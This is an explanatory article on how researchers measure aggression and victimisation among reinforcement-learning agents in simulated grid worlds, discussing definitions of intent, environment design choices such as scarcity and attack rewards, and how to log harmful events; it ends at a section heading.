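# Measuring aggression and victimisation in multi-agent reinforcement learning environments

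## What aggression and victimisation mean among learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, share one simulated world, and each agent's actions change the rewards available to the others. Some of these worlds let agents hurt one another. Researchers use them to study when learning produces harmful behaviour and which agents it harms, mostly by counting how often an agent strikes, how often others strike it, and how much it loses. These counts are usually called aggression and victimisation, terms that come from research on people and animals. In research on people, "aggression" implies an intention, which a simulator cannot record.

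### An orchard with a beam

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) contains a typical world of this kind. Five agents move around a grid of square cells, known as a grid world. Some cells hold apple trees, and an agent that walks onto an apple eats it and scores points. An eaten apple can grow back, depending on how many apples remain nearby. Each agent can also fire a short beam that covers the cell in front of it, the next cell beyond, and the cells to the left and right of the one in front. An agent hit by the beam returns to a spawn point, cannot act for 12 steps, and then has to walk back to the trees. The orchard resets after 400 steps.

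An agent scores only by eating apples, so hitting another agent adds nothing directly to the shooter's score. It can still help the shooter, because the agent that was hit is away from the tree for 12 steps plus the walk back, which leaves one fewer competitor for the apples.

The points are the reward. A step is one tick in which every agent acts, and a fixed number of steps ending in a reset is usually called an episode. An agent's policy is the rule that picks its action from what it observes. *OpenSocialJax* describes the environment's rules in a prompt for language models, but similar environments are also used for agents whose policies start out random. Training makes these agents more likely to take an action when more reward tends to follow it. If an agent tends to collect more apples after firing at a neighbour, it learns to fire more often, though nobody programmed it to.

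Mathematically, a world like this is a Markov game: the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and on the actions that all the agents take in it. In the notation of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), lightly adapted, it fits on one line:

$$\mathcal{G} = \langle N, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \mathcal{T}, \{r_i\}, H \rangle$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of possible states (every arrangement of agents and apples), $\mathcal{A}_i$ the actions open to agent $i$, $\mathcal{T}$ the function that gives the probabilities of the next state, $r_i$ the reward function of agent $i$, and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The agents usually see only part of the state. (The script letters have nothing to do with the payoffs S and T below.)

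### When hurting others pays

The orchard can pose a social dilemma, a situation in which each individual gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all of them make it. In the textbook version two players each choose once, to cooperate or to defect, and four payoffs describe everything that can happen. R is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma when the payoffs satisfy these conditions:

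- R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: cooperating together beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Three standard games pass, for different reasons.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed? | Fear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
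| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

When agents compete for apples, greed is the prospect of having the apples to oneself, and fear is the prospect of doing worse by staying peaceful against an aggressive agent than by fighting back. Leibo and colleagues studied this in Gathering, a two-player apple game they designed. They found that two aggressive agents typically take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

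Unlike the textbook game, the orchard has no action called "defect", only moves, turns and a beam. An observer can learn very little from a single shot, since it may hit nobody, or hit an agent that started shooting two steps earlier. The pattern over hundreds of steps matters, and the policy produces that pattern, so Leibo and colleagues apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies. Their sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting ones, where the long-run payoffs from pairing these policies satisfy the inequalities above. Researchers estimate the payoffs by playing trained policies against each other.

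Policies can be more or less aggressive, so the researcher picks a measure α of a policy's aggressiveness and two thresholds. A policy with α below the lower threshold counts as cooperative, one with α above the upper threshold counts as defecting, and one in between counts as neither.

Agents also have to learn how to be aggressive, which the one-shot game leaves out. In the 2017 experiments, agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explained this by the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival, whereas picking apples peacefully hardly depends on where the rival is. An agent may therefore score low on aggression because it never learned to use the beam well, rather than because it is restrained.

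### The psychologist's definition and the simulator's record

Psychologists commonly define aggression by its purpose. McCarthy and Elson (2018), in *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, use Baron and Richardson's standard definition of aggression as behaviour intended to harm another individual who is motivated to avoid it. Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, also require the perpetrator to believe that the behaviour will harm the target. A punch that misses is therefore aggression. Stepping on a stranger's foot by mistake is not, and neither is a dentist's drilling, because the dentist believes that the patient accepts it. The definition doesn't require anger, which Noba's teaching text *Aggression and Violence* classes as an internal response that may make aggression more likely but is not itself aggression, so a grid-world agent's lack of emotion does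 not rule out describing its behaviour as aggressive.

A simulator can log every position, action and reward without error, which no laboratory observer can do. Parts of the definition apply well to learning agents. The missed punch corresponds to an attempt without a hit, so a study that logs only hits will undercount aggression in the psychologist's sense. The target's motive to avoid harm also has a reasonable equivalent, because a hit deprives the target of reward, or the chance of it, and training pushes policies away from such losses. Leibo and colleagues reported that agents which learned from a larger store of past experience avoided the beam more easily.

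The element of intent in aggression does not carry over to learning agents. Leibo and colleagues made their agents explore by having them pick a random action part of the time, and by the end of training they still did so on one step in ten. At that rate, an agent with eight actions to choose from would fire about 12 times through exploration alone if it were in play for a full 1,000-step episode (0.1 × 1/8 × 1,000 = 12.5). These shots look the same in the log as those chosen by the agent's learned policy, and it is unclear whether even the latter should be called deliberate.

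McCarthy and Elson raise another problem with experiments on people, and it applies more strongly to grid worlds. If a participant can respond to an insult only by choosing how loud a noise to send back, the researcher will score the noise as aggression even if the participant meant to object or to calm things down. An agent in the orchard cannot warn, bargain or complain. The beam is the only action it can aim at another agent, so any policy that responds to others by doing more than moving will use the beam.

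Researchers who study animal behaviour mostly define aggression without reference to intent. Vermande and Sterck (2020), in *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*, a comparison of children and other primates, give the common definition as behaviour that inflicts damage or other unpleasantness on another individual, and note that research on humans often adds the clauses about belief and avoidance. *Aggression, Aggression-Related Psychopathologies and Their Models* describes how laboratories measure aggression by counting bites, timing the delay before the first bite, and recording threatening postures. Beam counts also measure only behaviour, so they can support only the behavioural definition.

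### Harm, competition, punishment and victimisation

Harm is any loss to an agent, whatever the cause. An agent that strips a tree so bare that its apples stop regrowing harms everyone in the orchard without firing at anyone. Competition is the struggle over the apples, and it need not involve aggression, since one agent may get to them first. Vermande and Sterck note that subordinate primates often defer to dominant animals or keep away from them, so a dominant animal can eat first without a fight. Agents may likewise divide the apples very unequally even when the log contains few attacks.

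Beam counts are most misleading when the harm is punishment, meaning harm in response to what the target did. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, trained agents in an apple world where firing a shot reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and a hit reduces the target's by 50. They linked the agents in a network and added the neighbours' rewards to each agent's own, so the best-connected agent was rewarded for apples collected by the most other agents. In a wheel-shaped network of five, the hub ended training with an average aggressiveness of 16.56, while the other agents ranged from 2.79 to 13.45. Well-connected agents like the hub mostly collected the least reward. Gao and Ventresca interpret their shooting as punishment of agents that depleted the trees.

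In a star-shaped network, the hub failed to learn this in three of five training runs, and the outer agents fired indiscriminately at one another, which the paper classes as selfish defection. Those outer agents scored between 13.33 and 24.52 when averaged over all five runs. The supposed altruist in the wheel scored within that range.

The hub's reward did include its neighbours' apples, which is some evidence for the more charitable interpretation. But the aggressiveness measure counts only how often an agent chooses to fire. It does not record the target or what the target had just been doing, and without that information nobody can tell a sanction from a grudge. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) gives a similar measure the less charitable interpretation. When successful zaps rose from about 3,300 to 12,000, the paper interpreted zapping as a prominent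 form of defection by one version of its agent. Yet the group's total welfare was higher when standard agents played with that version than when they played among themselves.

Victimisation is harm that an agent receives from others, which researchers can count in hits, steps lost or reward lost. It is an easier idea to defend than aggression, because a lost step is harm whatever the shooter intended. Researchers who study adversarial attacks also use the word "victim", but they mean a policy under attack.

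### The dispute over intent

Agents that fire only to get apples may still be aggressive. Anderson and Bushman separate the immediate goal of an act from its ultimate goal. A robber mainly wants money but harms the victim on purpose to get it, so robbery is aggression. For an agent, the open question is whether harm is a goal even at the immediate level.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way to test this from behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent as the one it chose. They applied the idea to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game whose coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When experimenters put the coin in front of the trained agent, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. By this test, it had never intended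 to get the coin, although it would have appeared to during training.

Suppose an agent in the orchard is trained only on its own apples and fires at a rival to clear the trees. Under this test, it intends to remove the rival from play, but not to reduce the rival's reward. If the rival were guaranteed to be out of play anyway, the agent should stop firing and eat. If the rival were instead guaranteed to lose the same number of points but stay at the tree, eating, the agent would have no reason to stop firing. The rival's lost reward is therefore a side effect. In a similar example from Ward and colleagues, a man sets fire to his garage for the insurance and his neighbour's car burns too. The psychological definition does not specify whether harm means removal from play or lost points, so it does not settle whether the agent "intends harm".

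The test can ascribe intent to any system that adapts its behaviour, which is a very broad class. Ward and colleagues consider it more apt the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. Checking every combination of outcomes is also infeasible in practice. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) instead compares a policy with the best and worst possible policies for reaching a given state, but it leaves environments with several agents to future work.

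People who defend words like "attack" and "retaliate" mostly argue that the words are useful. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of deception and trust among AI agents, argues that attributing a goal to an agent from the first half of a run makes the second half far easier to forecast, without making any claim about mental states. It also reports the objection that researchers observe a behaviour, give it a name from folk psychology, and then treat the name as proof of the mental state. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts "as-if" descriptions of goals but denies that they are evidence of real intentions. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues said that their model covered only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit" rather than from conscious deliberation.

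*Toward a Theory of Childhood Learning Disorders, Hyperactivity, and Aggression* calls aggression an observer's hypothesis about someone's intent, which is almost never testable even in people. If that is right, the critics' strict demand for proof of intent would rule out nearly all research on human aggression as well as the work on artificial agents. That seems a good reason to keep using "aggression" for harmful actions that a simulator can count. Words such as "sanction" and "selfish" imply more, and the argument that they help forecast behaviour justifies them only if the forecasts come true. For example, if the hub in the wheel-shaped network is punishing other agents, it should mainly shoot those that strip the trees, and shoot less often when they stop.

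## Designing a world in which agents can harm one another

Gao and Ventresca's hub learned to fire under rules they wrote, including the penalty for a shot and the loss from a hit. Anyone who builds such a world has to decide what the harmful action does, what penalty it carries, whether it directly earns a reward, how far it reaches, how long its target stays out of play, and how scarce the food is. These choices affect both how often agents attack and what a count of attacks means, and a careless choice can make the count useless.

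### What a hit does

In many apple worlds, a hit temporarily removes the target. The orchard's beam removes an agent for 12 steps, after which the agent can return and shoot its attacker. Temporary removal suits research on retaliation because the same two agents can meet many times in one episode. However, the harm varies with how many apples the agent misses while it is away, which may be several if the tree was full and none if it was bare.

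A hit can instead carry a fine, meaning that the target loses a fixed number of points, such as 50 in Gao and Ventresca's world. Fines are easy to add up. If a fine is the only effect, the target stays at the tree and keeps eating, so the shooter gains nothing from the hit itself, although it may gain later if the target learns to keep its distance.

Other worlds give agents health points, which attacks wear down until the target dies. MAgent2, a library of grid worlds for large numbers of agents maintained by the Farama Foundation, includes a team game called Battle. Each agent has 10 health points, loses 2 per attack and recovers 0.1 every turn. Five attackers striking together kill in a single turn, while a lone attacker needs six hits because its target heals between them. A target left alone for 20 turns recovers fully from a hit, yet a simple tally counts that hit the same as one that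 led to a death. Death is also permanent, so an agent that kills all its neighbours early has nobody left to attack and may finish the episode with a lower attack count than a clumsier agent.

Agents can harm one another without a weapon by depleting resources, as when one agent strips a tree bare. This kind of harm has no specific target to log. In the grid world of *In Trust We Survive* (2026), agents harvest resource tiles, which then spend some time in cooldown. The paper's conflict score is the number of conflicts per step, averaged over 30 runs, and corresponds to how often agents fight over the same spot. Crowding alone could raise this score, so it is better evidence of competition than of aggression. The paper also tracks the share of tiles in cooldown and the resources left at the end of each episode. Agents using its trust-based learning method left substantially more resources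 than the baseline agents did.

### Scarcity and time out of play

Gathering, the 2017 game by Leibo and colleagues, is a good place to see what scarcity and removal time do, because the game pays for nothing except apples. It has few rules:

- Eating an apple earns 1 point, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps, $N_{\text{apple}}$.
- The beam travels in a straight line in the direction the agent is facing.
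- An agent hit twice is out of play for $N_{\text{tagged}}$ steps.
- Tagging earns nothing for the shooter and takes no points from the target.

Leibo and colleagues varied the two delays, trained agents in each version for 40 million steps, and measured how often they used the beam. Agents became highly aggressive where apples grew back slowly or where tagged agents stayed out for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful and removals short. The differences mostly appeared early in training and persisted. When further training changed the rate of beam use, the rate almost always rose. The paper gives the rates only as plots, so only the direction of the effect is firm, not its size.

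Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict cost", which makes the second finding sound odd, since agents fought more when conflict cost more. But the target bears that cost, and the same steps are the shooter's profit. A rough calculation shows how the two delays work together. Suppose an agent can pick at most $c$ apples per step, because it has to walk between them, and the map supplies $s$ apples per step. Two agents sharing the map get $\min(c, s/2)$ each, and an agent alone gets $\min(c, s)$. If aiming and hitting twice takes $k$ steps without eating, and the tag removes the rival for $N$ steps, tagging pays when

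$$N\,[\min(c, s) - \min(c, s/2)] > k\,\min(c, s/2)$$

The left side is what the shooter gains while its rival is away, and the right side is what it gives up while aiming. The table uses invented numbers, with $c = 0.2$ and $k = 10$.

| Apples supplied per step | Each gets when sharing | One gets alone | Gain if rival is out 25 steps | Gain if rival is out 100 steps | Cost of aiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
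| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

When apples are scarce, tagging is worthwhile at either removal time. At 0.36 apples per step, it is worthwhile only if the rival stays out for the longer time. At 0.50 it is never worthwhile, because an agent alone on the map can't pick any faster than it did with a rival present. The calculation leaves out rivals that shoot back, and it treats a later apple as worth as much as an immediate one. Learning agents usually discount later rewards. At Gathering's default discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 25 steps away is worth about 0.78 of an apple now, and one 100 steps away about 0.37. Leibo and colleagues found that agents which discounted the future less attacked more readily, as expected if the benefit of tagging comes late. When apples were very abundant, even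 these agents did not learn to attack.

A low aggression score is weak evidence of restraint if it comes from a world with plentiful resources. Leibo and colleagues took their "cooperative" policies from worlds with abundant apples and short removals, and their "defecting" ones from worlds with scarce apples and long removals. The cooperative agents had learned in worlds where firing gained them little, and had not yet faced a stronger incentive to fire.

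The designer also has to check that two peaceful agents earn more reward than two fighting ones. If they don't, an agent that fires isn't disrupting a better arrangement, and "defection" is a poor name for what it does. When Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs from these policies, most of the versions that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, but some versions did not qualify.

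Removal time can also affect the score directly. Leibo and colleagues counted beam actions over a period and divided by the time during which both agents were in play. They don't mention excluding shots fired while the rival was out. An agent that fires 12 times in a 1,000-step episode purely through random exploration scores 12/1,000, or 0.012, if its rival is in play throughout. If the rival is out of play for half the episode, the same 12 shots give 12/500, or 0.024, though the agent's policy has not changed. This bias runs in the same direction as the reported effect of long removals, so a replication would do well to count only shots fired while both agents are in play.

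### What an attack costs the attacker

In Gathering, firing takes up a whole step, so an agent that fires gives up whatever else it could have done in that step. The Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts* describes the same rule for MAgent2, where an agent can either move or attack on each step. An agent next to a ripe apple gives up a lot by firing. An agent waiting for an apple to grow back gives up almost nothing, so it may fire at nobody in particular.

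When apples regrow slowly, agents have a stronger reason to remove a rival, but they also have more idle time, when firing takes little time away from collecting apples. Both increase beam use, so a count of shots can't show how much each contributes to the scarcity result. Counting only hits would exclude most of the idle firing, but also some shots that matter. An illustration in the Gathering paper shows one agent directing its beam at the spot where apples respawn as the other agent approaches. Such a beam may keep a rival away without hitting it.

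Many designers penalise agents for attacking. The settings in the Farama Foundation's *Config* include an attack penalty whose stated purpose is "to discourage attacking empty grid cells". If the penalty is too small, agents will keep making these wasted attacks, but if it is very large, they may stop attacking early in training, before they discover that removing a rival increases their reward.

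An attack action with two uses is harder to fix. In the Farama Foundation's *Gather*, 495 agents look for food on a map of 200 by 200 cells. An agent has to attack a piece of food five times before it can absorb it, but one such attack kills another agent. An agent that eats ten pieces of food and attacks no other agents has attacked 50 times, while an agent that kills 20 others and eats nothing may have attacked only 20 times. The peaceful agent therefore looks more aggressive by raw attack count. The count is usable only if the log records what each attack hit.

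### When attacks earn points

Under Gather's default settings, an agent earns 5 points for eating a piece of food and 0.5 for each attack on food. It loses 0.1 for any attack, 0.01 for every step, and 1 for dying. If all five attacks on a piece of food earn the 0.5, the agent gains a net 6.95 points (5 + 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.05). Killing another agent earns no points, so, as in Gathering, the killer benefits only by getting food that the victim would have eaten.

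Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017) reported in *MAgent*, the paper that introduced the original library, that agents in their gathering game first learned to rush to the food, but tried to kill each other when two of them came close. The paper gave no counts. In the current documentation, the game's maintainers expect agents to leave each other alone until food runs short, but this is a prediction, not a measurement.

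Battle directly rewards aggression. Two teams of 81 agents fight, and each agent receives a reward of 0.2 for hitting an opponent and a penalty of 0.1 for each attack. An attack therefore has a positive expected reward whenever its chance of hitting is above one half (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). The penalty for dying is only 0.1, which a single successful hit offsets. An agent that attacks often in Battle has learned the task, so its attack count can indicate how well it aims but not whether it would harm others without a reward.

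Zheng and colleagues found a more extreme case in their game Pursuit, where predators earn reward for each attack on prey. Groups of predators learned to surround and trap their prey, which let them collect reward on every later step. A victimisation score based on hits would be very high for the trapped prey, but the repeated attacks reflect the reward rule at least as much as anything the predators learned about competition.

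The game Survivor mixes payment for attacks with scarcity. Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, adapted it from MAgent to test a method for training hundreds of agents at once. Each game lasts 200 steps and has 160 pieces of food, worth 5 points each. An agent loses 0.01 per step, 0.1 for attacking another agent and 1 for dying. If it attacks as part of a group, however, it earns 1 point. (The paper's main text is inconsistent here. It mentions a reward for killing and, two sentences later, a small penalty for it. The figures above come from its appendix.)

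| | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | 230 | 630 |
| Food per agent | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Survivors | 227 | 490 |
| Share that died | 1.3% | 22% |
| Average reward | 946 | 674 |

The survivor counts and rewards come from 100 games played after training. Khan and colleagues elsewhere give the smaller group as 225 agents, which can't be right for a game with 227 survivors. They report that the agents in the smaller group gathered food and did not kill each other. In the larger group, agents near the food rushed in to eat, while those further away, near the walls, formed groups and attacked others. All the agents ran the same trained policy, so whether an agent ate or attacked depended on where it stood.

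Because Survivor has a group bonus, this result can't be read simply as Gathering's scarcity result on a larger scale. An agent in Gathering with no apples in reach gains from an attack only if it leads to apples. In Survivor, an agent can earn a point immediately by joining an attack, ten times the penalty for attacking. The bonus was the same in both groups, so it can't by itself explain why more agents died in the larger one. It does help explain why agents far from the food attacked in teams instead of spreading out or waiting.

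The reward figures also raise doubts about how peaceful the smaller group was. All the food was worth 800 points (160 × 5), and the agents lost a small amount of reward on every step, yet the average reward was 946. The only other source of positive reward that Khan and colleagues list is the bonus for group attacks. Either the agents made many group attacks that killed nobody, or the list of rewards is incomplete. Khan and colleagues report the number of survivors but not the number of attacks, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

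### How strong the attack is and how far it reaches

Designers can leave out explicit rewards. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, using grid worlds with populations of more than 60,000 agents in the largest runs. The agents eat, drink and reproduce once they have gathered enough resources. Each offspring gets a slightly altered copy of its parent's neural network, so behaviour that helps agents survive and reproduce becomes more common. An attack strikes every agent in the 3-by-3 square in front of the attacker. A dead agent's resources fall onto its cell, where the killer can eat them, so an agent can benefit from killing without receiving an explicit reward for it.

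In one set of experiments, Bejjani and colleagues gave attacks a strength of 10, 5 or 2.5 health points. They ran each version four times with different random seeds, on a map of 256 by 256 cells, for 2 million steps. Agents have at most 10 health points and in the standard settings are born with 5. A 10-point attack therefore kills any agent. A 5-point attack kills a newborn, but killing a healthy adult takes two attacks at 5 points and at least four at 2.5 points.

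With full-strength attacks on a map of this size, agents with vision attacked on 1.3 to 1.4 percent of steps in all four runs, and each attack killed between 0.75 and 0.78 agents on average. In a population of about 4,200, that comes to roughly 59 attacks and 45 killings on every step. When Bejjani and colleagues cut the strength to 5 points, agents attacked considerably less often and killed considerably fewer agents per attack. The population grew, and agents spent more time moving and eating. A further cut to 2.5 points made little difference. The paper gives exact figures for the full-strength attacks but shows the results for the weaker ones only as plots.

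The drop in deaths per attack is partly arithmetic, since an attack that does half the damage will kill less often even if agents behave as before. The drop in the number of attacks is more interesting. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that weaker attacks were less useful, so evolution favoured them less. Agents in Gathering also attacked more when attacks did more damage, although they learned from rewards and the agents here evolved without any.

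When offspring were more fragile, starting with 1 health point and healing at half the usual rate, agents attacked less often, and deaths per attack did not change significantly. Bejjani and colleagues suspect that these newborns have to concentrate on feeding early in life.

What an agent can see also affects how often it attacks. On a larger map of 512 by 512 cells, Bejjani and colleagues compared agents that could see their surroundings with agents that could not. The sighted agents attacked on 1.5 percent of steps and killed 0.75 agents per attack, while the blind agents attacked on 4.5 percent of steps and killed 0.38 per attack. The blind agents look three times as aggressive when measured by attempts. However, multiplying attack rate by kills per attack gives only about one and a half times as many killings per agent, because so many of their attacks hit nobody.

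Deaths per attack is also an unreliable measure of skill. One attack strikes nine cells, so it can kill several agents at once, and in one run on the 256-by-256 map blind agents averaged 1.07 deaths per attack. Bejjani and colleagues found that high kill rates among blind agents sometimes occurred when agents had clustered in one place, where even an unaimed attack would hit someone. A small population can also distort the attack rate. In one run on a 128-by-128 map, blind agents appeared to attack on 56 percent of steps, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 percent in the other three runs. That population was dying out, and averaging over its last few members raised the figure.

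Longer reach makes an attack safer for the attacker. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a world in which agents can strike at close range for high damage or fire projectiles from a distance for less. If one agent lands ten weak shots from far away and another lands two heavy blows, the first is more aggressive by number of hits, but the second may well be more aggressive by total damage. The proposed agents also carry genes and earn reward in proportion to the genes they share with others. The paper hypothesises that under scarcity, types sharing 60 percent of their genes might cooperate while types sharing 20 percent would probably learn to attack each other, but it reports no test of this.

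### Rules that confuse harm with something else

An agent that must eat to stay alive may have to choose between attacking and starving. If no agent can get through an episode peacefully, a high attack count shows only that training favoured agents that survived. Designers can reduce this pressure by making some necessities unlimited. In Neural MMO, a large game world for learning agents, food tiles empty when an agent harvests them and grow back at a random time, but water tiles never run dry, according to the *game wiki*. Agents there can fight over food but don't have to fight over water.

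*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) turned hunger off so that losses from starvation would not obscure the agents' strategies. Its agents are language models in two hostile factions of three agents each, on a grid of 8 by 8 cells. Turning hunger off also removes one ordinary reason for conflict, so the results are weak evidence about fighting over scarce food. The paper also enlarged the grid from 6 by 6 so that the factions would not be forced into contact on every turn, which is sensible when measuring how often agents choose to clash.

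According to the same paper, deaths can't be interpreted if an overseer periodically eliminates agents, because a winning faction gets the same score whether it killed its opponents or the overseer removed them. Neural MMO has a similar problem because its scripted characters also fight. An agent killed by a scripted character has been harmed, but not by a learning agent, so a victimisation score that includes such deaths overstates how much the learning agents harm one another.

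Team rules can hide harm too. Battle does not register attacks on an agent's own team, so a log of registered hits will contain no aggression within teams, even if agents try to attack their teammates. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, by contrast, treats attacks on the other faction as legitimate strategy and counts only attacks within a faction as conflict. Each choice suits its game, but a score of zero means something different in each, and a reader who sees only the scores could not tell which meaning applies.

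The table compares the main designs. "Direct reward" means points the attacker receives for the attack itself, excluding any food it gains afterwards.

| World | Effect of an attack | Cost to the attacker | Direct reward | Reported behaviour | Main risk for the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Leibo and colleagues | Two hits remove the target for a set time | One step | None | More beam use with scarce apples or long removals | Idle shots; shots fired while the rival is out |
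| Gather, Farama Foundation | One attack kills | One step and 0.1 points | None for attacking agents; 0.5 for attacking food | No counts | Feeding and killing use the same action |
| Battle, Farama Foundation | Takes 2 of 10 health points | One step and 0.1 points | 0.2 per hit on an opponent | No counts | The reward itself produces attacks |
| Survivor, Khan and colleagues | Can kill the target | 0.1 points | 1 point for a group attack | 227 of 230 survived; 490 of 630 survived | Group bonus; attacks not counted |
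| Evolving populations, Bejjani and colleagues | Takes 10, 5 or 2.5 health points from all in a 3-by-3 square | One step and some energy and water | None | Fewer attacks and fewer deaths per attack below full strength | Crowding and dwindling populations |

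## Recording harmful events and labelling them

Many of these counting problems arise because researchers save only totals, such as the number of shots per episode. An event log instead lists every harmful action in chronological order, with the agents involved, the outcome and the circumstances. Researchers can decide afterwards what to count, and readers who disagree with that choice can make their own count.

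### Attempt, hit and effect

The word "attack" can refer to an attempt, a hit or an effect. The attempt is the harmful action, such as firing a beam, whether or not it hits anyone. The hit is the beam's contact with a target, and the effect is the loss the target then suffers, which may be close to zero.

Attempted attacks can be hard to count because an agent may choose an attack that the game doesn't let it carry out. Clean Up is a game in which seven agents pick apples, clean a dirty river so that the apples keep growing, and can zap each other with a beam. *Clean Up*, the documentation of an independent copy of the game, describes a cooldown of 10 steps, during which the beam can't fire again. If an agent's policy picks "fire" on each of 100 steps, the agent fires about 10 beams, but a log of chosen actions would show 100 attempts. Each agent receives a signal, READY_TO_SHOOT, that shows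 whether its beam is available. A researcher who saves this signal can leave out the 90 or so "fire" actions that produced no beam.

Hits by the same beam can also have different effects. *Allelopathic Harvest Open*, from the same set of documentation, describes a game in which 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. The first hit freezes and marks the target. A second hit before the target recovers removes it from play, with a penalty. Two such hits on one agent therefore do more harm than one hit on each of two agents.

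A log with the following fields keeps such cases apart.

| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Step | When the agent fired and, if later, when the loss occurred | Nobody can tell who struck first |
| Attempt number | One number per shot, shared by all its hits | One shot that hits two agents looks like two shots |
| Actor | The agent that fired | Scripted characters get mixed up with learning agents |
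| Target | Each agent hit, or blank | Attacks on food look like attacks on agents |
| Outcome | Missed, froze, removed or killed the target | Weak and deadly hits count the same |
| Cost to the actor | Points and steps given up | Costly punishment looks the same as a free shot |
| Cost to the target | Points and steps lost | Harm has to be guessed from the number of hits |
| Positions | Where both agents stood and faced, and the nearest food | Fights over food look the same as fights elsewhere |
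| Recent history | What the two agents had done shortly before | Every hit looks unprovoked |

When a shot misses, the target field should stay blank. The nearest agent in front of the shooter is a reasonable guess at the intended target, but that guess should go in a separate column because some shots are not aimed at anyone.

Recent history needs no separate record if it consists only of earlier hits, because those are already in the log. Other provocations, such as stripping a tree, will be missing unless the researcher records them too. For agents that explore by taking random actions, like those in Gathering, it also helps to record which shots were random. For agents that draw every action from a set of probabilities, the researcher can record how likely the policy was to fire at that moment.

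### What Melting Pot reports

Researchers who use someone else's game can record only what the software makes available. This can vary widely within Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's suite of more than 50 games for learning agents. Several of the games, including Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest, have a beam for zapping other agents. But *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) uses the average reward of the agents under test as the suite's main measure, which can be calculated without knowing who zapped whom.

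The engine underneath the games can report zaps. *DeepMind Lab2D* (Beattie, Köppe and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to get data from it. An observation is a value that the game produces on every step. An event is a message that the game's script sends only when a chosen condition holds, for example when a beam reaches an agent. Events suit an attack log better, since most steps contain no attack. A separate channel carries settings that rarely change, and it would be a good place to read the removal time. However, whoever writes a game decides what it reports, so the available data can differ between games.

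Little evidence has been published on individual games. In August 2022, a user who needed zaps to calculate a peacefulness score found that the interface did not expose them. According to the user's report, *Meltingpot initial trials*, the game treated zaps as "world observations", which are values about the whole game that the agents do not receive. Allelopathic Harvest was the only game the user found that tracked such observations, and accessing them took extra code.

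That report came out before version 2.0 of the suite, so it may not describe the current games. The introductory page of Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* mentions the zapper only as something a human player can fire, and Google DeepMind's guide to extending the suite does not describe a zap record either. In the independent copy of Clean Up, each agent by default receives an image, the READY_TO_SHOOT signal and the number of other agents that helped by cleaning the river on that step, but no count of harmful acts.

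The current scripts may still send zap events, because documentation often leaves out such details. Anyone who needs a zap record should check both the events and the world observations in the script for the exact game and version they plan to use.

Records can also be lost in the wrapper, the code many people use to translate these games into the format a training library expects. The wrapper in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.meltingpot_compatibility* removes world observations from what each agent receives. This makes sense for training, since agents are not supposed to see the whole map, but a researcher who saves only the agents' observations will lose any zap record along with the map. The equivalent code from PyTorch includes an error message written as if an image of the whole map were the only world observation a game should have.

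If a game doesn't record harmful events, a researcher can try to reconstruct them from actions and positions. When agent A fires towards agent B and B disappears on the next step, A probably hit B. This method fails when A and C both fire at B on the same step, or when a hit leaves the target on the map. Adding an event to the game's script is more reliable. Google DeepMind's guide recommends building games from reusable components, and if several games share a beam component, one change to it could add the event to all of them.

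Even a perfect record of zaps is not always a record of harm, because a zap may start a contest that the agent firing may well lose. Beattie and colleagues describe Running With Scissors, a zero-sum game in which two agents walk around collecting rock, paper and scissors. When one agent zaps the other, the episode ends and the game compares what they hold. In the extreme case, an agent holding only rock that zaps an agent holding only paper loses 1 point, and its target gains 1.

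### Hits, losses and targets that don't match up

The simplest log has one row per attack, with one actor, one target and one loss. Some attacks don't fit this format.

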